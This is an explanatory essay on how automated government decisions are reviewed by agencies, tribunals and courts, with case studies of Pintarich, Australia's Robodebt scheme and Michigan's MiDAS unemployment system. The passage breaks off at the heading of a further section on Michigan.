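# Human review of automated government decisions, inside the agency and by tribunals

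## How a decision made by a computer can be reviewed

Government agencies use computer systems to work out who gets a benefit, how much tax a person owes, who may enter the country and how much home care an older person will receive. Some of these systems only prepare a file for an official. Others produce an automated decision, meaning a result that no human decided or that a human only signed off as it appeared on the screen. In human review, a person re-examines that decision, usually because the individual concerned objects. Review by an official of the same agency is called internal review; it is also called reconsideration, objection or administrative review in statutes. The reviewer may also be a judge or a member of a tribunal, an independent body that hears appeals against agency decisions and is less formal than a court.

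An Australian advisory council listed the tax office and the departments of defence and veterans' affairs as users of automation as early as 2003, according to Ng's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021). Humans may now become involved later in the process. Justice Kerr, dissenting in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), observed that Australian departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions and involved humans only on review. Paul Miller wrote *A New 'Machinery of Government'* as the New South Wales Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about that state's agencies. He expects mistakes in turning law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful conduct in these systems. Such a mistake can affect everyone in the same position without any of them noticing.

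### One refusal, step by step

Suppose a statute grants a housing supplement to anyone with a monthly income under $1,500. It doesn't count compensation for losses as income, and it lets the agency pay someone over the limit if a refusal would be unreasonable. Dana, an applicant, earns $1,200 in wages in March, and her insurer pays her $900 for a stolen bicycle. The agency's program takes both deposits from a data feed, calculates her income as $2,100, and rejects her application.

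No human has looked at anything yet. The program had only two numbers and no field for what the $900 was for. In *Addressing Disconnection*, a 2021 law journal article, Huggins explains how such errors get into code. Each instruction has one fixed meaning, and programmers prefer yes-or-no questions and commonly lack legal training. Even a correct translation of law into code goes out of date when the law changes, and Huggins reports that Australia's parliament amended its Social Security Act about once a month between 2013 and 2017.

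The clause about unreasonable refusals is even harder because it requires judgement about one person's circumstances. According to the *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal laws, Senate committees check whether a bill would let a computer make discretionary or evaluative decisions, and whether fixed criteria could limit consideration of the merits of the individual case.

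Dana learns of the refusal from a decision notice, the letter or online message that gives the outcome, the reasons and how to challenge the decision. If her notice says only "income above limit", she may conclude that the agency has her wages wrong, or that the agency is right. She may also not know that a computer made the decision. When Miller wrote, agencies had no general duty in any Australian jurisdiction to tell anyone that they used automated tools, and they did not seem to do so routinely.

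Suppose Dana asks for internal review. An official opens the file, sees the two deposits and reads whatever she has sent in. The official can normally do anything the original decision-maker could do, including granting the supplement. Dana usually pays no fee, but she goes a few weeks without the money and has to find the insurer's letter. Whether the review succeeds depends a good deal on what the official does with the file. Running the same program on the same data will give the same refusal, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's result without testing it, also makes a refusal more likely.

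If the official confirms the refusal, Dana can appeal to a tribunal, whose member does not work for the agency. The agency hands over its documents, and Dana can add new evidence and often explain herself at a hearing. The member carries out merits review, which means working out the right decision and replacing the first one with it. (The Australian phrase is the "correct or preferable" decision.) The member can therefore take the $900 out of the calculation. If Dana's wages had come to $1,600, the member could still consider whether a refusal would be unreasonable. To appeal, Dana has to wait months, sometimes pay a fee, and bear the strain of arguing against an agency that does this every day.

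A court is the last step, and it considers the narrower question of whether the decision was lawful. In judicial review, the judge checks whether the agency had the power to make the decision, read the statute correctly, followed a fair procedure and considered what it had to consider. Counting an insurance payment as income is a misreading of the statute, so Dana has a good case. But a judge who agrees with her will usually set the refusal aside and send the matter back, and the agency may refuse again on some lawful ground. If her only complaint were that the agency should have been more generous, the judge would probably not help. Court fees and lawyers would also cost her far more than a tribunal appeal, and in Australia the loser often has to pay the other side's costs as well, as the taxpayer in *Pintarich* did.

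An opaque system can count against the agency in merits review, but in judicial review it tends to count against the individual. On merits review, Ng cites the legal scholar Janina Boughey's argument that a tribunal member who cannot understand how a system reached its result might not be satisfied that the result is the correct or preferable one. On judicial review, two Canadian immigration cases concerned Chinook, software that helps visa officers process applications. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* discusses *Haghshenas*, in which the judge held that a refusal does not become unreasonable because software helped to produce it; a challenger has to connect the tool to a concrete error. In *Mehrara* (2024), the applicants wanted the court's record to include the officer's Chinook notes, the risk indicators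 and the underlying spreadsheet. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the judge excluded all three as irrelevant to the review the applicants had asked for. They still won because the officer's reasons did not match their evidence, but an applicant whose case depended on the risk indicators would have had a much harder time.

### When a computer's letter is not a decision

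Dana can use this route only if the refusal counts in law as a decision. Australia's main statute on judicial review, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, applies to a "decision" of an administrative character made under an enactment. In *Pintarich*, the Federal Court split two to one on whether a letter produced from a template showed that the tax office had made a decision.

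Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office put his debt at $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, and the request went to an officer, Ian Celantano. The two men spoke by phone in early December, and Celantano noted that he wanted the tax paid in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank.

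Celantano then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated and sent a letter that he never read. The office agreed in the letter to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid on the last day. The office kept asking for the interest, and in May 2016, after reconsidering several times, it waived only part.

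Pintarich wanted the court to hold the tax office to the letter, not strike the letter down. He argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014, so its less generous 2016 decision was beyond its powers.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with the taxpayer that the letter, on its natural reading, meant the payment would clear both tax and interest. But they ruled against him, holding that a decision needs both a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses the conclusion. Celantano, who wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much, had reached no conclusion about the interest. The judges took their test from a 1999 case about a refugee tribunal member who had signed his ruling shortly before a late submission arrived. In that case, everyone accepted that the member had made up his mind, and the dispute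 was about whether he could still change it.

The majority's result has some merit. The statute allows a waiver only if the decision-maker is satisfied of certain things, for instance that special circumstances make it fair, and nobody in the office had yet considered them. The two judges accepted that people might see the outcome as unfair and might find official letters harder to rely on, but they thought this type of situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

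Justice Kerr accepted the same facts and the same reading of the letter, but would have found for Pintarich. His test was whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority, the request was on his desk, and he meant to send a letter. If he had dictated the letter, got it back with a mistake and signed it unread, it would still have bound the office. Kerr thought it artificial to treat the payment date in the letter as a decision but not the interest. He also doubted that the problem was rare, given how many agencies automate, and warned that the law's idea of a decision cannot stay fixed as more decisions are made without human thought.

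The judges disagreed mainly about whether a "decision" is what an official concluded or what the agency issued. Kerr took the second view, which would not bind an agency to every mistake. He pointed out that Australian law sometimes lets a decision-maker treat a seriously flawed decision as void and decide again, though the tax office chose not to make that argument. His approach would have required the office to justify going back on its letter, whereas the majority required it to show only that no one had considered the interest, which is easy to show when a computer generated the letter. Kerr's approach seems better, at least where an agency has chosen to let software write to people in its name.

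How far the case reaches is less clear. Ng thinks it casts doubt on whether fully automated decisions are reviewable under the 1977 Act, and fears that agencies will have an incentive to automate to avoid judicial review. The judgment is narrower. The majority said that earlier cases on what is reviewable under the Act gave little help, and accepted that their test might not suit every issue. The case also involved a human, who acted carelessly and had not made a decision. Still, the reasoning extends easily to Dana's refusal, where no person reached a conclusion, so there may be no decision to review. Ng adds that the constitutional route to the High Court, which is for claims against an "officer of the Commonwealth", may not cover a machine either. The High Court could have considered what counts as a decision, but on 17 October 2018 it refused to hear Pintarich's appeal because his prospects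 of success were insufficient (The Tax Institute, 2018). A senior tax official then told senators that the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable, according to Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*.

Parliament has mostly relied on clauses in individual statutes that treat a computer's output as the agency's own decision. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government*, a consultation paper from late 2024, counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. A 2026 disability insurance bill would go further. iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* that it would let computers make "evaluative determinations", a term that covers even forming a state of mind. Such clauses can secure a person's access to review, but they also widen what a machine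 may decide. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review.

Courts can treat an agency's action as a reviewable decision even when the agency calls it something else. The law firm Moray & Agnew's *Actions speak louder than intent* describes a 2026 case in which Australia's online safety regulator had sent the platform X a "complaint notification". A tribunal found that this was a reviewable decision because it had the content of a removal notice and a practical effect on the applicant, and the Federal Court left that finding standing. An officer sent the notification, so the case does not settle what happens when no human acts.

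### Choices in the design of internal review

Agencies differ in what they mean by internal review, including who does it. The reviewer may be the same officer, another officer, or a separate unit with its own managers. Few people would choose to have a complaint decided by the officer it is about. In Pintarich's case, an officer named Celantano recommended refusing the waiver, and the refusal went out in a Deputy Commissioner's name. The first request to reconsider went to the same Deputy Commissioner, who refused again. The next went to an officer other than Celantano and led to the partial waiver. That request also included a new eight-page submission, so the change of officer may not explain the different result.

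The reviewer may make a new decision or only check the earlier one. For Dana, this difference matters more than who the reviewer is. An official who checks whether the program applied its rule properly will find that it did, since $2,100 is more than $1,500. An official who makes a new decision has to determine what her income was.

Review can start at the person's request or on the agency's initiative, for example when it samples refusals or reopens cases after someone finds a bug. If the agency waits for requests, it misses people who did not understand the notice or lacked the energy to object. Depending on the statute, internal review may be optional, so that Dana could go straight to the tribunal; compulsory, so that she must finish it before a tribunal or court will hear her; or the only remedy apart from judicial review. A compulsory first step spares the tribunal many simple cases,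 but it also causes drop-out, the loss of people with a case between stages. A fall in appeals can then be mistaken for success.

The person may have a few weeks to object, and the agency has a deadline to respond. If the agency misses it, the law may treat the objection as refused, so that the person can take it further, or as granted. If the law attaches no consequence, a slow agency can keep the person at the first stage indefinitely.

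Under a rule of suspensive effect, the agency does not enforce the decision, or continues payments, until the review ends. Without such a rule, delay benefits the agency. The tax office's demand for interest was $344,604.90 when it refused Pintarich's request in May 2015, and the balance had grown to $361,222.47 when it refused again that August. Stopping a payment can harm a person on a low income before the review even begins.

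The reviewer also needs an override, the legal power to replace the system's result. Even a senior official who can only correct the inputs and rerun the program lacks this power. The last choice is whether reviewers have a duty to report errors to the people who own the system. If the official who restores Dana's supplement tells nobody about the insurance payment, the program will refuse the next person who receives one for a missing bicycle. Fixing the rule, data or code for everyone affected is called systemic correction, and without a duty to report errors it depends on someone's initiative.

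### The case for each reviewer

The usual arguments for internal review are speed, cost, volume and access. An official can correct a simple error in days without a hearing, and an agency can hire enough staff to handle tens of thousands of requests, which no tribunal could do. Reviewers have direct access to the agency's records and can ask the technical team what a code means. But they also share the agency's managers, guidance and reading of the law, so if the guidance is wrong, they will apply it anyway.

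Tribunals are independent, so the member has no stake in defending the system. They also hold hearings, where Dana can mention the bicycle without knowing beforehand that it matters. A form would have captured that detail only if it included a question about it. Tribunals publish their reasons, which lets other applicants, advisers and journalists see that a rule is failing.

How well a tribunal can review an automated decision depends on its resources. Australia replaced its Administrative Appeals Tribunal with a new Administrative Review Tribunal under a 2024 statute. In February 2026 parliament widened the new tribunal's power to decide without an oral hearing, as the law firm Hall & Wilcox explains in *No hearing?* (2026). By July, Taylor's *Law Council of Australia notes equity issues in ART reform bill* (2026) was reporting on a further bill and on the tribunal's operational pressures.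 A decision on the papers is still independent, but it is no better than a form at bringing out facts that nobody thought to ask about.

### Questions for comparing cases

Benefits, debts, visas and care packages have their own rules, and countries arrange review differently. Six questions make the cases comparable.

- Does the route reach people? A right that the notice hides, or that people give up halfway, corrects little. The number of successful reviews has to stand beside the number of wrong decisions, where anyone knows it.
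- Is it fast enough to prevent the harm, and who carries the loss while it runs?
- Is the reviewer independent of those who built the system and those who answer for its results?
- Can the reviewer see how the system worked? Secrecy can defeat even a determined challenger. Ng describes a 2015 case in which an Australian tribunal treated source code that the country's electoral commission had developed itself as a trade secret, outside the reach of freedom of information law.
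- Can the reviewer change the result, or only ask the agency (or the program) to try again?
- Does one success help others? Here courts have a limit of their own. As Huggins points out, Australian judges can rule on how an agency has turned a statute into code only when an actual dispute reaches them. By then the system may have repeated the error thousands of times, mostly against people who never complained.

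## Robodebt: tribunal rulings that did not stop an unlawful system

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, recovered supposed overpayments of welfare. A computer program did nearly all the work. Pilots began in 2015, an online version followed in September 2016, and the scheme ended in June 2020. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that it produced 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Anyone with a debt could ask for internal review and then for two rounds of merits review. Terry Carney, who sat on the tribunal that heard the first round, ruled in March 2017 that the method was unlawful, but the department kept using it for another 32 months.

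### How the program made a debt

Centrelink pays benefits by the fortnight. Recipients who work must report their earnings for each fortnight, because a higher income means a smaller payment. The tax office holds the total that an employer paid over a longer period, sometimes a whole year. Justice Kyrou's speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), which he gave as president of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), explains that Robodebt divided this total by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's true income in each one. If the person had reported less, the department asked for an explanation, usually online. If the person did not reply, or the reply seemed unsatisfactory, the department raised a debt and added a 10% "recovery fee" on the assumption that the recipient was at fault.

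A simplified example shows what this does to someone with uneven earnings. Suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100, reaching zero at $1,300. Sam is employed by a hotel all year but has shifts in only 13 of the 26 fortnights. She earns $2,000 in each of those and claims nothing. In the other 13, she earns and reports no income and claims the full benefit. The hotel tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 over the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

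| In the 13 fortnights when Sam claimed | What happened | What the program assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $600 | $600 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $5,850 |
| Debt with the 10% fee | $0 | $6,435 |

Averaging gives the right total when a person's income stays between the $100 threshold and the $1,300 cut-off every fortnight. If Sam had claimed throughout and earned $400 in one fortnight and $800 in the next, her benefit should have fallen by $150 and then by $350, or $500 in all. Averaging her income to $600 reduces the benefit by $250 twice, which is also $500. Errors appear when income falls below the threshold or above the cut-off in some fortnights, because the benefit can't rise above $600 or drop below zero. The false debts therefore fell mainly on people with the most irregular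 work, such as students and casual staff.

The law required Centrelink to use the income a person actually received in each fortnight. In December 2014, before the scheme started, the department's lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Kyrou notes that averaging was allowed only as a last resort in very rare cases. The department had matched its records with tax data for years before the scheme, but a mismatch then led an officer to check the file and, often, to ask the recipient and the employer for more information. Officers checked about 20,000 such files a year, according to an extract from the Royal Commission's report on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers in New South Wales, and recipients had to disprove the department's figure. The scheme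 covered payments as far back as 2010–11, so Sam might have needed payslips from several years earlier.

### From reassessment to the Federal Court

Sam's first option was an informal reassessment, in which Centrelink looked at the debt again, perhaps with new payslips. The next was a formal internal review by an Authorised Review Officer, a Centrelink official who had taken no part in the original decision and could vary or replace it. Sam had to complete this formal review before going to the tribunal. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry*, a 2025 issues paper by a body that monitors Australian administrative law, describes evidence that Centrelink refused some people a formal review or diverted them into reassessment, and gave others conflicting information about their rights or too few reasons to know what to dispute. A person who accepted reassessment as the final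 answer would never have reached the tribunal.

Authorised Review Officers had the power to cancel a false debt, but they worked with the department's view of the evidence. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews in 2017, told the Royal Commission that people in the department thought they could rely on tax office data when they couldn't contact an employer. She agreed that averaging could produce inaccurate figures. A reviewer who accepted the department's view would check the averaging calculation, find it correct and confirm the debt.

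The next step was the AAT's first tier, where hearings were private and informal, the member asked the questions, and the applicant was normally the only party in the room. Either side could then ask the second tier to decide the whole matter again, with the department present as an opponent. The Federal Court heard appeals from the second tier, but only on questions of law. A person could not appeal a first-tier decision straight to the court.

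Few people with a Robodebt notice seem to have got a tribunal ruling on averaging. Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, publishes no figures on how many people ask for internal review, how long they wait or how many succeed. Kyrou counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it, or roughly one decision for every thousand people with a debt. This is a crude measure of drop-out, since some people won earlier and others probably appealed on different grounds, but a much better measure would still show that hundreds of thousands of people never had a hearing.

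### The rulings and the department's response

When Carney received an averaging case in early 2017, he used a statutory power to make the department answer specific questions of law, and he invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and in its written submissions it did not answer two of his questions or discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney set the decision aside. He reasoned that a tax total isn't enough evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight to prove an overpayment, and that without that proof there is no legal debt.

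He ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In September 2017 he learned by email that the tribunal would not renew his position after almost 40 years of service. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. She also found that the 114 or so decisions in the department's favour had not considered the statutory provisions relevant to whether averaging was lawful, so they gave the department less support than their number implies.

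The AAT did not publish first-tier decisions, for what Kyrou calls "privacy and historical reasons". Welfare recipients have good reason not to want their finances online, though a tribunal can remove names. Because the decisions were unpublished, Sam, her adviser and journalists could not have found Carney's ruling. Outside the tribunal, only the department could see how many members had rejected its method. The department did not mention Carney's ruling in later cases, although the government's rules for its own litigation required it to.

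The department's lawyers reviewed the first-tier decisions, found no error of law and concluded that there was no ground for an appeal. That was a poor reason, because the second tier could reconsider the merits without any error of law. And if Carney had made no legal error, the department had no basis for its other averaged debts. A recommendation from May 2018 gave the more candid reason that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena", with "a risk that the whole approach of the [Robodebt scheme] would be undermined".

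The department justified continuing the program by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected averaging. This argument had some merit, since first-tier decisions don't bind other members and an agency may reasonably think that one member got the law wrong. But the department should have appealed one of the conflicting rulings to settle the question. Instead, it chose to lose individual cases, giving up one debt each time, and kept the program unchanged for everyone else.

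Senior people also failed to learn what the tribunal was deciding. Bundy admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read Carney's ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) described a branch of 400 people and about 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. It's understandable that she did not read them all, but this one concerned the basis of the whole scheme. Nobody told the department's secretary either, even though the secretary had a legal duty to take relevant tribunal decisions into account. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that neither the department nor the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had any system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising significant ones with senior officers.

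Two other reviews might have ended the scheme. The federal Ombudsman's report of April 2017, a month after Carney's first ruling, did not mention whether averaging was lawful. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* recounts that the department had defended averaging with in-house advice that contradicted the 2014 advice. In 2018, after Carney published a critical article and another member ruled against averaging, the Department of Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion. The firm's August draft concluded that the method was impermissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

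### What the courts added

Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and on 27 November 2019 Justice Davies made orders in her favour. The judge used "irrational" in its legal sense, meaning that the decision-maker had no evidence capable of proving that Amato owed the money. Carney had given much the same reason in March 2017. The Commonwealth consented to the orders after accepting that averaged tax data alone could not establish the debt, so, as BTW Media (2026) points out, they did not follow a contested trial on the whole scheme. But they were public and came from a court. That month the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

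In 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* and called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". He thought the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or, if it disagreed with them, appealing to a court. The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion. A second settlement in 2025 cost a further $548.5 million, including about $475 million in compensation, and brought Carney's total to $2.4 billion. People who had paid did eventually get their money back through some form of review, but years late and only because some of them could take a case to court.

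In the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), published in July, Holmes concluded that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the tribunal's decisions, and that secrecy had shielded the Department of Social Services from the publicity that would otherwise have followed. In the preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she listed the AAT with the Ombudsman and others as checks that had not hindered the scheme at all. This seems a little hard on the members, who cancelled the debts in front of them and had no power over the program. The criticism fits the tribunal as an institution better, since it held hundreds of similar rulings and had no procedure for alerting anyone to the pattern.

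Holmes recommended that both departments identify significant tribunal decisions and pass them to senior officers, and that the tribunal publish first-tier decisions with important legal or policy consequences. She also recommended that Services Australia not pursue a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows it to, which would give review something close to suspensive effect. Under Robodebt the department had deducted money from current benefits and seized tax refunds. Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 concern a general legal framework and an audit body for automated decisions. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) made adverse findings about two of the six people whom Holmes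 had referred to it.

### The new tribunal

The AAT's successor, the Administrative Review Tribunal, opened on 14 October 2024. Kyrou described five changes in the legislation as a response to Robodebt:

- The tribunal must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for policy or administration.
- It can require an agency to attend a first-tier hearing. The AAT could only demand written submissions.
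- Its president must tell ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council about systemic problems that appear in its cases.
- A Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members, including the president or a deputy president, can decide cases that raise an issue of significance to administrative decision-making. Other members, apart from judges, must then take its decision into account in similar cases.
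- The Administrative Review Council is back. It had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, just as Robodebt began, and it can investigate a systemic problem and have its report tabled in parliament.

Kyrou believed that with these powers the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. Someone would have brought Carney's ruling to the president, who would have sent the next averaging case to the panel. The department would have had to attend, and the panel's decision would have been public. This is plausible, and the process would have given the tribunal a way to correct systemic errors without the agency's cooperation.

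An agency can still avoid a ruling by settling, as Kyrou conceded. Sam would get her money, and the panel would have no case to decide. In the AAT's last full year, parties settled or otherwise ended 81% of second-tier social security cases without a tribunal decision. Many of those settlements were no doubt good for the applicant, but they set no precedent for later applicants.

The new statute also weakens a duty that the department neglected. Holmes said the duty to assist the tribunal included telling members about earlier rulings that cast doubt on the scheme's legality. An agency that is not taking part in a case now has to assist only with the steps that the statute or the tribunal requires. The Department of Social Services counts as not taking part in first review unless the tribunal orders otherwise or the department asks to participate. Publishing important rulings should make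 up for some of this, since members can look them up themselves.

Until December 2020 Centrelink had used another shortcut, income apportionment, which spread a person's pay across benefit fortnights when a pay period overlapped more than one. In August 2024 the AAT's decision in *FTXB* cast doubt on how the department was recalculating the affected debts. On 23 October, nine days after the new tribunal opened, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review those debts under its own interpretation of the law, not the one in *FTXB*. This was an early test of whether agencies would follow the tribunal. The Ombudsman noted the announcement in a postscript to *Learning from merits review* and promised a separate publication on it. The department was open about its disagreement this time, so advisers and applicants could challenge it, but publishing a tribunal decision does not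 make an agency apply it to other people.

There are also signs that the reporting duty works. The tribunal issued its first notice of a systemic issue in 2024, and the responsible ministers replied, according to a Council statement quoted in a freedom of information request on the website Right to Know. The statement didn't give the Council's reasons for investigating or not, which the requester had asked for. Another systemic issue led the Council to open an inquiry into how the tax commissioner recovers family assistance debts. The Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026) records that the government had introduced a bill that deals with parts of that problem. The Council has also been preparing a statement on how agencies should implement court and tribunal decisions, according to its *Meeting of ARC 25 May 2026* (2026).

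Carney thinks the reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but do much less to prevent or respond to systemic harm from automated decisions. The record so far mostly supports his view.

### Internal review and the argument over two tiers

In March 2025 the Attorney-General asked the Administrative Review Council to examine the whole path that social security cases take. The Council received 15 submissions between August and September of that year (Administrative Review Council, 2025). Its report was due by 30 June 2026, according to the Council's *Social Security Inquiry* page, but at the end of July the members were still discussing how to finalise it.

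The review route is much the same as in Sam's time. Today she could ask a subject matter expert to explain the decision, apply to an Authorised Review Officer, and then seek first and second review in the new tribunal. She could now also take a first-review decision directly to the Federal Court on a point of law. Authorised Review Officers still have no legal deadline. Services Australia aims to finish 70% of formal reviews within 49 days and warns applicants that the queue is long. The legal aid commissions' national body, National Legal Aid (2025), asked the Council to recommend clearer explanations and a 90-day limit. A limit would help people whom the delay discourages from going to the tribunal, but an understaffed agency might meet it by confirming decisions faster.

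The government first proposed to abolish the second tier of review but kept it after welfare advocates objected. The Council is now considering whether that was right. The case for two tiers is partly that the first review is quick and informal, and the department's absence makes it less intimidating for applicants who have no lawyer and may have had bad experiences with Centrelink. Applicants who present their case badly get a second chance. Legal aid services can also save their lawyers for the harder cases that reach the second tier. In 2023–24 the AAT received 6,824 social security applications at the first tier and 1,121 at the second.

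Ian Callinan, a former High Court judge, recommended abolishing the second tier in a 2019 review of the AAT. He objected to one tribunal member reviewing another, and thought a second chance might make both the department and first-tier members less careful. The second tier also costs time and money, and other kinds of case with vulnerable applicants are handled without one. Critics add that applicants must go through internal review and first review before they can negotiate with the department. About half of second-tier cases settled, which suggests some could have ended months earlier if the department had taken part earlier.

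Robodebt partly supports the critics, because two tiers let the department keep unfavourable rulings out of public view by not appealing. The publication rule and the panel now address that problem without removing anyone's right to a second review. Callinan's point about careless decisions is harder to judge from the figures. In 2023–24 welfare recipients started 789 of the 858 second-tier cases about payments, and 257 of those led to a changed decision. Either first review still misses errors or people present their cases better the second time, but these were only the cases that somebody thought worth pursuing. Unless first review improves much, a single tier would leave people like those 257 with only an appeal to the Federal Court on a point of law, or the hope that the president would send their case to the panel.

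## Michigan's unemployment system: appeal rights that people never heard of

Robodebt continued even though tribunal members kept ruling against it. In Michigan, few cases from a similar system reached a judge. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and alleged fraud against 49,910 people. The program could question a claimant, conclude that she had lied and start taking her tax refunds without any official reading the file. Federal law gave anyone whose claim the state denied the right to a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal, which in Michigan meant an administrative law judge. But only about 7% of the fraud cases went through an appeal, and many people learned of the accusation after the deadline to appeal had passed.

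### How silence became fraud

MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with records from employers and from state and federal agencies. It searched current claims and those from the six years before its launch, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. A mismatch could arise because a woman said she had been laid off and her former employer said she had quit. It could also come from "income spreading", which averaged wages much as Robodebt did, but over a quarter of a year. In its notice to Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants who brought *Cahoo*, the agency listed wages of $733.45 for every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014.

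After a mismatch, the program sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire. They had to say whether they had intentionally given false information, then pick a reason for believing they were entitled to the money. The choices included "I needed the money" and "I did not understand how to report my earnings or separation reason".

The program processed the answers with "logic trees", branching rules that the agency wrote and a software company, FAST Enterprises, coded. Certain answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant had denied any intent, and so did failing to respond. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in detail and noted that MiDAS had no programming that could determine a claimant's intent.

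The claimant had a short deadline at each stage, while the agency could take a year. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the case is named, had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013.

| Stage | Rule | Cahoo's case |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 10 days to reply online, 14 days on paper | Posted to her online account in May 2014 |
| Determination | No reply counts as intentional fraud | 27 May 2015 |
| Appeal | 30 days | Deadline in late June 2015 |
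| Collection | Demand letter, then tax refunds, then wages | $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty |

The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, the maximum under state law. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, an article from the small-business association SBAM, reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

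CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had advised the agency to make clear on the questionnaire that the inquiry concerned fraud, to state the sums at stake, and to avoid implying that a reply was voluntary. The agency's new form followed none of this advice, and it dropped the old form's warning that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding. CSG had also wanted an examiner to review each decision that the system recommended. Its advice on staff was less helpful to claimants. It urged the agency to change a culture in which officials hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh, and it proposed that an examiner who disagreed with the system should need a manager's approval.

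### Where the messages went

Claimants who chose to "go green" received everything in an online account, with an email asking them to check it. Cahoo no longer had a claim, so she saw no reason to log in. She admitted she sometimes deleted the agency's emails and left its letters unread. Teddy Broe, a plaintiff in a separate case, had also stopped using his account when his benefits ended. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit worked from the claimants' allegation that the agency sent no emails. Later evidence showed that it had emailed at least some of the five claimants, although Cahoo said her emails gave no hint of anything important.

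Paper notices were not much more reliable. Kristen Mendyk chose to be notified by mail, then moved. Several letters came back undelivered, including a 2014 collection letter for $30,080, and the agency did not check whether she knew about the findings. Yet between May 2014 and July 2016 it collected $5,983.71 by seizing her tax refunds and garnishing her wages. An agency that can find a person's employer to collect a debt could use the same information to notify her of the debt.

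The agency had some grounds for blaming the claimants. They had agreed to keep their addresses current or check their accounts, and someone in Hyon Pak's household apparently opened his account on the day his notices arrived. Mendyk admitted misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake. These facts weaken the individual lawsuits, but they do little to justify treating an unanswered message as proof of dishonesty.

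Even people who opened their messages could be confused, because the agency sent two decision notices with the same title and form number. In one it explained why it thought it had overpaid, and in the other it asserted, without giving reasons, that the claimant had misled it or concealed information. The agency did not mention that people with good cause could appeal late. The claimants alleged that staff told callers they had missed their chance to appeal, even when they still had that right because no notice had reached them. They also claimed, citing the state's Auditor General, that the agency left over 90% of calls to its help line unanswered.

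Proving that a notice never arrived could take years. In Lillian Scott's case, an administrative law judge found that she had received notice of the fraud decision. The state appeals court held that substantial evidence did not support this finding, but the case went to Michigan's Supreme Court and was back before the appeals court in May 2023 (*Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity*, Michigan Court of Appeals, 2023).

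### What the state found when it looked again

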